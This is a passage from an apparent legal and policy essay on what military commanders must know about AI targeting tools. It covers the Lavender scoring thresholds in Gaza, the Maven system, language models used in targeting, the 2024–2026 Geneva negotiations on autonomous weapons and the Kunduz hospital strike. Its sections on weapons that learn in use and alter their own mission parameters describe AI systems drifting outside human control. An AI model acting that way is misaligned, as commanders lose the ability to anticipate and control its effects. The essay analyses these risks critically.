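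*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that human involvement arguably matters most in setting the threshold, since a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. The threshold also affects proportionality. If each strike would kill 15 bystanders, an attacker using the threshold of 90 should expect about 17 bystander deaths for every militant killed. Among the names added by lowering the threshold, the figure is 25, because four strikes in ten kill no militant. A commander who weighed 15 deaths against one militant would underestimate the bystander deaths per militant in both cases, and by much more in the second.

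Changing the definition of a militant has a similar effect. The senior officer told +972 that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then listed police and civil defence personnel. The accuracy check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas. But Hamas also ran ministries, and working for a ministry does not by itself make a person a lawful target. If 900 of the 9,000 correct names in the first column were civil servants who took no part in the fighting, the true error rate would be 19 per cent instead of 10. A commander therefore needs to know what the testers counted as correct.

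### What a human check adds

A human check can correct many of these errors if it uses new evidence. Suppose informants' reports confirm 80 per cent of real militants and wrongly confirm 20 per cent of other people. The next table applies these rates to the 10,000 added names.

| Confirmation required | Names that pass | Share wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only that the person is a man | 10,000 | 40% |
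| One human source | 5,600 | 14% |
| Two independent human sources | 4,000 | 4% |

Checking that the target is a man removes none of the added names, assuming they are all men. The second source helps only if it is independent of the first, and two informants who repeat the same rumour count as one source. With two good sources, a commander could rely on the list even at the lower threshold and would need to know fairly little about the software. If she has none, her decision depends almost entirely on the software's state, much as it would with an autonomous weapon. A lower threshold therefore calls for more corroboration, but the accounts from Gaza describe the army lowering the threshold and also requiring less corroboration.

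An intelligence officer who defended the practice told +972 that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. Thorough checks would certainly have slowed the campaign. The Post describes a targeting centre with about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If each soldier vetted names for eight hours a day, checking 37,000 names would take less than a day at three minutes per name and 77 days at five hours per name.

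Whether such a delay is feasible depends on the target. An army may have minutes to stop a crew that is about to launch a rocket, but it can usually wait to attack a low-ranking member asleep at home. The officers said the army mostly bombed the people Lavender marked when they were at home. The argument from lack of time is therefore weakest for the junior militants it was meant to cover. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the customary duty to verify targets still binds it.

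The senior officer gave a different reason for relying on the program, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger can distort judgement, and a score might help correct for that. To show that the score helps, the army would have to compare the program's errors with those of its analysts, and neither +972 nor the Post reports such a comparison.

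Senior commanders may not have known there was a threshold to ask about. According to the Post, intelligence reports did not show them whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. A commander would still have had to ask where a name came from, because the answer could change her judgement. But the main failure was the state's, because a label on each recommendation would have told her without her asking. British policy requires such a label.

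Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, doubts that approving strikes individually achieves much. He argues that when software produces thousands of targets and people approve each in seconds, the signatures show little about who is dying or on what scale. This seems right about the officers who sign, since each sees one name at a time, but whoever sets the threshold and the rule on corroboration sees the whole list and, in the first example, can expect 5,000 wrong names before anyone approves a strike. Article 57 also covers planners, so there is a good case for counting the person who sets the threshold as a commander.

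### Maven from 2024 to 2026

The American military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines data and intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five commands.

Early in 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and in snow Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. A commander in 2024 could have used these figures to avoid relying on Maven in snow. They are now out of date because developers have changed the software many times since. They also don't include a false-alarm rate.

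Maven has since grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. In March the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered that Maven become a formal programme by the end of the fiscal year. In October the Marines opened it to all their commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

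The officials gave no accuracy figures. A count of targets struck shows how fast the system works, but not how many recommendations were wrong or how long people spent checking them. Given the growth in users, around half probably started in 2026. In the box game described earlier, people needed practice and feedback to learn where a program failed, and a new user at headquarters may get little of either.

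Maven's state can change in more than one place. The Pentagon's AI chief told Harper's conference audience that his staff push out new algorithms and that operational units then reconstruct the process to improve it. Two units could therefore use the same algorithm but follow different procedures for turning its output into targets. A commander who borrows staff or targets from another unit should ask about both its algorithm and its procedure.

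According to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Having one system to record makes changes easier to track, but it may also remove a check. Officers who once compared two systems could notice when they differed, whereas two screens that draw on the same Maven data will usually match even when the data are wrong. According to the official summary, Patriot crews reinforced one another's mistake about the navy jet in a similar way.

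### Language models whose weights stay fixed

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Armed forces use general-purpose models for office work, and some use them for targeting. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

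Such a model is usually frozen in the sense that nobody changes its weights between versions. Its answers to a headquarters can still change from day to day, because they also depend on the instructions, data and stored notes that the system supplies with each question.

Suppose an officer asks a language model to list the military vehicles mentioned in 60 reports from one district. If the model has a standing instruction to include anything that could be military, it lists 40. If someone changes the instruction to include only vehicles that two reports confirm, it lists 12. Like Lavender's threshold, the instruction affects how many items the system lists, and the officer may never see it.

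The data connected to a model can matter just as much. If a clinic moved into a warehouse yesterday and the report has not reached the database, the model will describe the building as a warehouse. Some products also keep a memory of earlier conversations. If staff once used the model in an exercise where the warehouse was an enemy depot, that claim might appear in an answer during a real operation. Engineers could truthfully describe the model's weights as frozen, but a system with a memory still changes its behaviour as people use it, so for the commander's purposes it is learning.

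| Part of the system state | Example of a change | Who can usually make it | How staff can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | A newer model replaces the old one | The supplier or the ministry | A version label on each answer |
| Instructions | "Possible" targets replaces "confirmed" targets | The supplier, the ministry or the unit | A saved copy of the instructions |
| Connected data | Reports from one district stop arriving | Intelligence or technical staff | The date of the newest document |
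| Stored memory | A note from an exercise stays in the system | Any user, often without noticing | A list of stored notes, or memory switched off |

Testing a language model is harder than testing software that gives each image a fixed score, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. If it leaves out a warning about the clinic in one answer out of ten, a tester who asks once has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, and would have to ask 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. For targeting, a ministry should probably switch off the model's memory, keep its instructions constant, and repeat a stored set of questions after every version change.

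Two American policies could conflict on who controls model versions. In its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Pentagon sought to have suppliers' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires government approval for suppliers' material changes. The two are compatible if testers can finish their work within a month. But the approval requirement does not cover instructions that a unit writes for itself.

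### Whether advice needs a legal review

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 applies to software that only advises. The Protocol does not define "weapons, means or methods of warfare". The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) acknowledges that armed forces have used software for decades without much concern about its legality. Maps and telephones also influence attacks, and they do not undergo legal review. Buchan, however, counts software that helps to identify targets as a means of warfare.

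One scholarly proposal would require a review of software that makes humanitarian law harder to apply, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations, and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. Lavender, as the officers described it, would meet all four criteria, while a program that schedules lorry repairs would not. A language model would meet them when planners use it to rank targets but not when clerks use it to write letters, so reviewers should assess a particular use of the model, together with its instructions and data.

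The Lieber Institute article reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It warns against an overly legalistic approach to what counts as a weapon, and recommends looking at what each function does and whether international law regulates it. It also compares buying AI to buying a service, because suppliers keep changing the product. A single review at the time of purchase is poorly suited to such a product. For a program that scores people, the review should specify the lowest permitted threshold and the corroboration required, so that an officer who wants to use a lower one must consult the lawyers again.

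The dispute matters less for Israel and the United States, which Article 36 does not bind, than for Britain and Germany. Even a favourable review would not settle whether a particular strike was lawful. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, is about an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates humanitarian law. The published evidence supports this conclusion more firmly for officers' reported use of the program than for every possible use. With a high threshold and two independent sources, analysts could use the same scores as leads to investigate.

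Article 57 applies in either case, because a person still decides on the attack. West considers decision-support systems alongside autonomous weapons when she asks what commanders need in order to rely on AI, and the duty to verify does not depend on which of the two found the target. The commander needs to know where the recommendation came from, how often similar ones are wrong, and what other evidence supports it. The state can put this in a few lines attached to each name:

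> Version 7 of the software recommended this name with a score of 83, above the threshold of 80. Analysts checked 20 people with scores from 80 to 89 and found that 8 were not militants. One human source confirms this name. Nobody has confirmed in the past nine days who uses the phone.

A commander who reads this has good reason to ask for a second source and a fresh check of the phone before approving a strike on the person's home. If she receives only the name and the word "approved", she has to ask for the rest of the information.

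## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

No treaty specifies what a commander must know about a weapon that has changed since its tests. Between 2024 and 2026, government experts in Geneva negotiated a text that came close to addressing this. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

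The group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled. The experts would agree on the content of possible rules before governments decided whether to make them binding. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft and revised it as the talks went on. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains automatic transcripts of the delegates' public statements.

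The text covers lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This includes the 80 drones in the valley. It excludes a program like Lavender, which only recommends targets, and an FPV drone if the pilot picks the target. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair confirmed on the last day that the text covers a weapon that itself determines which objects to attack within a class of targets.

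### Limits on a weapon that learns in use

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, recommends that states prevent a system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft does not define mission parameters, but a neighbouring clause lists limits on an operation, including its target types, duration, area and number of engagements.

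Suppose a commander sends a learning weapon to attack military vehicles in an area of 20 square kilometres for two hours. If the weapon extends its search to 30 square kilometres, it has clearly modified a mission parameter. If it learns to treat tractors as gun carriers, the area and the time stay the same, and its settings still specify military vehicles. A narrow reading of the clause allows this, but a broader reading rules it out because the weapon has changed the types of target it attacks. The broader reading fits the clause's purpose better, because the draft presents the clause as a way to ensure human judgement and control, and the commander did not approve attacks on tractors.

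The word "significantly" also allows a series of small changes. A weapon that enlarged its search area by 2 per cent after every mission might never make a significant change, but after 35 missions the area would have doubled. Testers could detect the cumulative change by always comparing the weapon with the version the state reviewed.

The clause does not cover a supplier's update, because people make that change. However, the draft recommends that states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The winter update to the drones would qualify because it tripled the false-alarm rate. This wording deals with retraining more directly than the American directive, which protects "critical safety features" without defining them, but it sets a higher threshold for review than the ICRC's 2006 guide.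 It does not specify who makes the modification, so it could also apply to a weapon that modifies itself.

Two other clauses concern what people know about a weapon. States should ensure an understanding of its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects through realistic tests and through guidance and training for operators and the responsible chain of command. They should also train personnel to understand what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances where personnel expect to use them.

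On 28 January 2026 the Chair discussed the draft online with observers, including states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports the objections without naming the speakers. Some were concerned about the word "significantly". A few pointed out that suppliers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after changes.

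The draft's recommendation on training does leave a gap, as the objection says. A crew that completed its course in October has had the recommended training, even if a January update makes the drones mistake tractors for gun carriers. Observers cannot block consensus, and the Chair did not mention a new rule on training when he presented his revision in September.

### "Must", "should" and "shall"

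According to Acheson, a few participants also complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, and wanted them to be obligations. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates an obligation, while "should" makes a recommendation. The Geneva text also uses "must", often for duties that states already have under other law, such as the duty to suppress violations.

In the December draft, all the clauses described above use "should", so they are recommendations. The draft adds that states "must" take its measures into account when they design, develop and use these weapons, but a state can do so and still decide against following them.

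By 4 September the paragraph on legal reviews apparently used "must", since Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, listed it among the paragraphs with that verb. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that each "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to a state only as far as that state's own obligations go. On this reading, the stronger verb changes little, because Germany already has to review new weapons under Article 36 and Türkiye does not take on that duty by joining the consensus.

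The change still has some value, because "should" might have suggested that Germany's existing duty was optional. It is weaker as evidence of customary law. Türkiye stated that it accepted the formulations without acknowledging them as settled custom, and other states outside the Protocol could say the same.

### From the December draft to the final report

The Chair issued a revised text on 5 June and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. After another round of suggestions in August, he circulated a revised report on 3 September, and the group adopted the final version by consensus the next day. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

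The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the main parts of the July draft. The table combines that description with what the Chair and delegates said in September. Delegates were still finishing the report on the evening of 4 September, so the adopted wording may differ slightly from their descriptions.

| December 2025 draft | What changed | Result |
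|---|---|---|
| Bans use if it is impossible to anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | The July draft and the September revision keep the ban | Kept |
| The system should not significantly modify its mission parameters by itself | In September "material" replaced vaguer terms | Kept, with new wording |
| States should carry out legal reviews, including of significant modifications | By 4 September "must" had replaced "should", subject to each state's own obligations | Stronger verb, little new duty |
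| States should ensure an understanding of capabilities and effects | In September this became ensuring that people can understand them | Weakened |
| No requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | The July draft added one, and the September revision gave explainability less weight | Added, then partly weakened |
| States should restrict use to military objects | The July draft left this out | Deleted |
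| States shall refrain from making or acquiring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The July draft kept this, and the Chair removed it on 3 September | Deleted |

According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair used "material" throughout because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. He seems to have been discussing the clause on mission parameters, which Türkiye was still commenting on the next day. It is unclear from Türkiye's statement whether the clause kept its explicit reference to machine learning. Even without that reference, the clause would probably cover learning during use, since this is one way a system can modify its own mission.

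The Chair did not define "material". Lawyers often use the word for something that could affect a decision. If states read it that way, a change is material when it could alter a commander's judgement about an attack. That would cover the tractors, and also a series of small changes that together could alter that judgement.

He said he changed the clause on understanding because understanding is difficult to ensure. Although he has a point, since no ministry can guarantee what a commander understands, the new wording requires less of the state. A ministry whose commanders had never heard about the tractors would have fallen short under the December wording, but under the September wording it might comply by printing the test results in a manual that commanders could have read. On Belgium's reading of "feasible", a commander's failure to read the manual would then count against her. A ministry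 that wanted to do better could give crews a short test on the current version's errors.

The requirement for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable addressed another complaint from January, when some participants noted that earlier language on these qualities was missing. According to the United Nations transcript, Chile objected in September that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three. If Wood is right that soldiers need to know when a weapon fails more than why it fails, the change matters fairly little to a commander. It could matter more to investigators, who have to find out why a drone struck a tractor.

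The ICRC wanted states to restore the restriction to military objects by limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. To show the risk of allowing other targets, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The limit would also make updates easier to test, because engineers can photograph an enemy tank from every angle but cannot list every civilian vehicle that might carry soldiers.

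The Chair removed the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he thought "should" would risk watering down existing obligations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted or objected to the removal.

It is harder to establish who asked for the changes, because the Chair usually referred only to "some delegations" and states discussed the paragraphs on human control in informal evening meetings. At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought in many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

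### How predictable a weapon must be

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August the UN and the ICRC renewed the call for a ban on unpredictable weapons, including those that become unpredictable during use. A weapon that learns in use could therefore pass its tests and later fall under the ban.

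Much depends on what the user has to predict. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The commander using the drones in the valley cannot tell which tractors they will hit, but with current test results she can estimate how many civilian vehicles they will hit.

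If the law required a commander to predict each strike, it would rule out almost every weapon that chooses its own targets. Many systems that no longer learn once deployed would meet a requirement to predict the overall harm. Systems that learn during use would still be a problem, because their error rate can change between the last test and the attack.

In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed restoring the limit on targets and banning weapons that target people. It did not propose a separate ban on unpredictable weapons, but pointed to the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and to the July requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The September revision weakened one of those four requirements.

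Russia opposes additional restrictions. Its delegate says in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons could reduce harm. He considers human control important but wants each state to choose its own methods. Each ministry would then decide what to tell its commanders about a system's learning.

The United States objected to the term "human control". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference matters for a weapon that learns in use, because a commander can judge in good faith from an old test report and have no control over what the weapon has learned since. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph on the human role, and the Chair's summary of the final report includes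 both control and human judgement. By September the American delegate was mainly asking that the text state existing law correctly and make clear where it went further.

Türkiye said that these references to control create no new legal standard. It also understood the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has authorised in advance. A drone that learns a better route around a jammer would be acceptable on this view. Türkiye did not address whether a drone may also learn to recognise targets differently while staying within those limits.

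These governments are right that existing law covers a good deal. Article 57 and the customary rules on precautions already give a commander reason to ask whether a weapon is learning. But a general duty of care does not specify which tests a supplier should repeat after an update or when a ministry should brief a crew. According to Varella, Pakistan argued that states should judge the proposed safeguards by whether they meet today's challenges, regardless of the wording humanitarian law has used before. That standard is more useful for systems that change after testing.

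### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Review Conference was to make the next decision. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the convention to advance to negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

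Those 163 votes could not override an objection in Geneva. On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia raised procedural objections. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

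The clauses on learning and modification are not themselves binding, and a protocol would bind only the states that accept it. The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003. In the meantime, ministries can copy the clauses into their own rules, as governments can with the non-binding Political Declaration. The group also has time to define a "material" change and to link updates to new training.

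### What the text asks of the commander

The December draft does not expressly require an individual commander to know a system's learning stage, and the Chair described no such addition in September. The draft's measures on learning, modification, testing and training are for states to carry out. The draft also confirms that individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, but leaves their duties to existing law.

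Some clauses imply that the people in charge know a good deal about the weapon. Under one, a human should assess the legal obligations that arise from how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, which would be difficult without knowing its error rates. Under another, states should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects. A commander who does not know that a weapon's learning is switched on may be unable to anticipate its effects, but it is the state that would then have failed to meet this clause.

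The ban on using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" could apply to the commander more directly. Suppose the drones have been learning for six days, and the ministry's testers measured their error rate last night but have not told her the result. The ban does not apply if it is enough that somebody on her side can anticipate the effects. But if the person ordering the attack must be able to anticipate them, she cannot use the drones until she has the result. The December wording allows either reading. The experts could settle which is correct in 2027 by adding "by those responsible for their use" to the ban.

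## The Kunduz hospital strike and responsibility for not knowing

By October 2015, at least 35 people in the American command in Afghanistan had received an email giving the location of a hospital in the city of Kunduz. On 3 October an American aircraft destroyed the hospital's main building. Many people on the American side could have foreseen that the attack would hit a hospital, but the two officers who decided on it did not know this.

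The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital. An AC-130U gunship, which circles a target and fires from its side, carried out the strike. The strike involved no learning system, but it is relevant here because the crew and the ground commander lacked or misread information that their own side had about the target and the hospital. Military investigators had to decide whether the officers in charge should have known that the building was a hospital.

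### From take-off to the first shot

Taliban fighters had seized Kunduz on 28 September. American special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held the police headquarters. On the night of 2 October, an Afghan unit planned to take a compound belonging to the Afghan intelligence service, which the American ground force commander could not see from his position. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) uses the gunship's recordings and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

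The gunship took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft supporting the troops had run out of ammunition. Its crew left without a briefing or a chart of protected sites. The hospital had been on the American no-strike list for almost a year, and a headquarters emailed its location to the aircraft at 18:47. The aircraft's data link failed at 21:09, before the email arrived, and the failure also prevented the headquarters from watching the gunship's video. Nobody at the headquarters checked whether the crew had received the location, and nobody there read it to them over the radio, which still worked. The crew did not ask for it.

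The crew then moved farther from the city to avoid an air defence threat. Their sensors were less precise at that distance. An air controller on the ground gave them the correct coordinates of the intelligence compound, but the camera pointed at an open field 329 metres away. The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital. The navigator asked if this was the target. The controller, who could not see it, confirmed 15 seconds later that it was.

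When the gunship later moved overhead, the camera operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed to the intelligence compound. The operator understood that distance had made the first reading unreliable, and told the crew he wanted to be certain of the target before they declared anyone hostile. But the navigator told the controller on the ground only about the open field, so the controller never learned of the correct reading.

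The crew asked for a description instead. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, while the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. The crew decided that the hospital was the target.

They could have caught the mistake by reading out the coordinates of the compound they were watching. Investigators measured the hospital at 928 metres from the police headquarters and the intelligence compound at 506 metres, in nearly the same direction. The hospital and the intelligence compound were therefore about 440 metres apart, far enough for the ground commander to notice the difference on a map.

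Shortly after two in the morning he heard gunfire and concluded that the Afghan convoy was under attack near its objective. The convoy was about nine kilometres away and nobody was firing at it. The gunship's crew had been watching it and sending him updates, but they did not challenge his order. They had observed the hospital for 68 minutes without seeing a weapon or a hostile act. Starting at 02:08, they fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes.

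The crew radioed the target's coordinates to a headquarters a minute before firing, but nobody there acknowledged or plotted them. MSF staff started telephoning American officers at 02:19. The investigators give both 02:25 and 02:33 as the time a headquarters realised what the gunship was hitting. The order to stop came at 02:38, so 19 of the 30 minutes of firing followed the first call.

### What the investigators said the commanders should have known

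The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later reported 42 deaths, a figure that CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* records as unverified.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, had asked the investigators whether the ground commander and the aircraft commander "had a duty to know" that the building was a hospital. They answered that both did and that both had the means to find out. The ground commander's force had received the hospital's location, and the aircraft commander could have asked headquarters for the no-strike list by radio. Campbell approved this finding.

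The military inquiry's reasoning fits the test proposed earlier for Article 57, that a commander must know a fact if it could change her judgement and she can feasibly obtain it. The inquiry lacks a court's authority, but its reasoning carries some weight because the armed forces were judging their own officers. The investigators also found that the crew had failed to take feasible precautions. They cited Article 57 in finding a breach of the law of war, even though the United States has not joined the Protocol.

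Ignorance was only part of the problem. The investigators found that an officer, evidently the ground commander although his name is redacted in the published version, "willfully violated" the rules of engagement. He had authority to defend forces under attack, but he used it to order fire that would clear the way for the Afghan unit. They also thought it unreasonable to believe that even the intelligence compound was a lawful target. An accurate sensor would have saved the hospital, but on these findings the strike would still have been unlawful.

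CENTCOM (2016), the American command responsible for the region, accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not regard these violations as a war crime, a label it said is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Sixteen people, including a general, faced possible discipline. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining, but nobody was court-martialled. The military also began loading the no-strike list into aircraft before take-off, so crews no longer depend on a message arriving in flight.

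Doctors Without Borders (2016) called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths and the loss of the hospital, and rejected the idea that an attack must be intentional to be a grave breach of the law. Its request for an inquiry by the independent International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission had gone unanswered. The organisation also asked the military who should have called off an aircraft that had lost essential communications over a crowded city. The investigators criticised several headquarters for failing to supervise the mission but did not identify one person who had that job.

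### When ignorance is a crime

The duty to take feasible precautions does not depend on intent. A commander who skips an easy check can violate that duty without meaning any harm, and her state is responsible for the violation. The violation alone is not enough to convict her of a war crime.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, accept that a commander could meet this standard by launching an autonomous weapon that she knows will kill civilians. But they think she would not meet it if the weapon made its own targeting decisions in complex and changing surroundings. They add that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified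 risk, is not enough for the ICC.

MSF's objection has more force under Additional Protocol I, which makes certain attacks grave breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully". The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol interprets this word as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted it similarly. The Protocol did not apply directly at Kunduz, because the United States is not a party and the conflict with the Taliban was not between states. Even if recklessness were enough, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody recognised a serious risk of hitting the wrong building and went ahead. The camera operator's warning is evidence of doubt, but a crew member later said that the description of the gate had left them completely certain.

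National law can punish less serious fault. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence, so lack of intent does not by itself explain why nobody faced a court martial. According to CENTCOM's summary, senior commanders also considered the equipment failures and other mitigating factors. Doctors Without Borders' *MSF Initial Reaction to US Military Investigation into Kunduz Attack* had already used the words "gross negligence" in November 2015.

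Superiors can also be convicted under command responsibility, which makes them liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by their forces and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 86 holds superiors responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude it was happening or about to happen, and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent or suppress it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes.

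The two wordings can lead to different results. Suppose a drone crew deliberately attacks farmers, and reports of the attack sit unread in a colonel's inbox. The colonel had the information, so both articles could apply. If the colonel had never asked crews to report what they hit, that information might not exist, and Article 86 would be harder to apply. Many lawyers think Article 28 would still cover a colonel who neglected to find out.

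### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias come close to applying "should have known" to a drone, so that a commander would answer for faults in its software as she does for crimes by her soldiers. They acknowledge that command responsibility is based on a relationship between people, but argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous cyber weapon "resembles and replicates" the one with soldiers. In their view, both soldiers and weapons act with limited independence inside a system through which the commander gives orders, monitors what happens and corrects it. With weapons, she does this by technical means.

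Comparing a new software version to a new recruit works well for supervision, because an officer has similar reasons to watch both closely. The comparison works less well for criminal liability, because Article 28 requires the commander's forces to have committed a crime. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a gun carrier has neither intent nor knowledge, so there is no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for. The duty to punish does not carry over either, since engineers can repair or withdraw a drone but a court cannot try it.

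Command responsibility still covers the people who work with the machine. If an operator knowingly uses a faulty version against civilians and the commander lets it continue, the ordinary rules apply. A treaty could also create a new, separate offence of negligently supervising an autonomous weapon.

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, has proposed adapting command responsibility to learning weapons through a standard he calls "dynamic diligence". Commanders would have to keep adjusting how people and the weapon work together, assess its performance frequently, and revise limits such as how long and how far it may operate. This suits a weapon that learns in use, because a check made at launch may be out of date a week later. But a captain who borrows drones for one afternoon cannot do this. The duty would fit better with the officers who keep the weapon in service, if the state gives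 them testers and the authority to switch off the learning.

Jonathan Kwik's approach puts more weight on the risk a commander knowingly takes. A commander who realises an autonomous weapon may well hit civilians and launches it anyway is more blameworthy than one who never thought of the danger. If only that awareness counted, however, commanders would have a reason to avoid learning about the risks, by leaving messages unopened or telling technicians not to report test results. Courts can treat such behaviour as evidence that a commander suspected the truth. Suspicion is harder to prove against someone who was merely disorganised, and the Kunduz investigators described failures to check and pass on information rather than a plan to avoid it.

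### Four cases with an updated system

Suppose a commander sends the retrained drones, with learning switched off, to search a snowy road for military vehicles. The new version mistakes about one in five snow-covered tractors for a gun carrier. A drone destroys a tractor and kills the farmer driving it. The commander's country is a party to both Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute.

| What the commander knew | Her responsibility | The state's responsibility |
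|---|---|---|
| Her staff told her about the fault and she ignored it | Breach of the duty of precaution, and possibly a crime | Responsible for her breach |
| Nobody told her, but she could have asked | Probably a breach, but rarely a war crime | Responsible for her breach and for not telling her |
| She could not have known | None | Solely responsible if it should have found the fault or passed on what it knew |
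| Her staff told her the system was frozen, but it was learning | None, unless she had reason to doubt them | Solely responsible if the person who misinformed her made an honest mistake |

**The commander was told and ignored it.** Her staff tell her about the one-in-five error rate and her scouts report tractors on the road, but she launches without any restriction. She has broken Article 57, and the state is responsible because the Protocol makes it answerable for the acts of its armed forces. Whether she has also committed a crime depends partly on the number of tractors. If there is one, the software has a 20 per cent chance of marking it, and launching despite that risk looks like recklessness. If there are 20, the software will mark four on average, and the chance that it marks at least one is almost 99 per cent if the errors are independent. She can then hardly deny knowing that civilians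 will be hit in the ordinary course of events.

That would not guarantee a conviction at the ICC. A prosecutor would have to prove a particular offence, such as launching an attack knowing that it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the drones were likely to destroy a battery that was shelling a town, the court might not find four tractors clearly excessive. She would still have broken the duty of precaution if she could have waited an hour for the road to clear.

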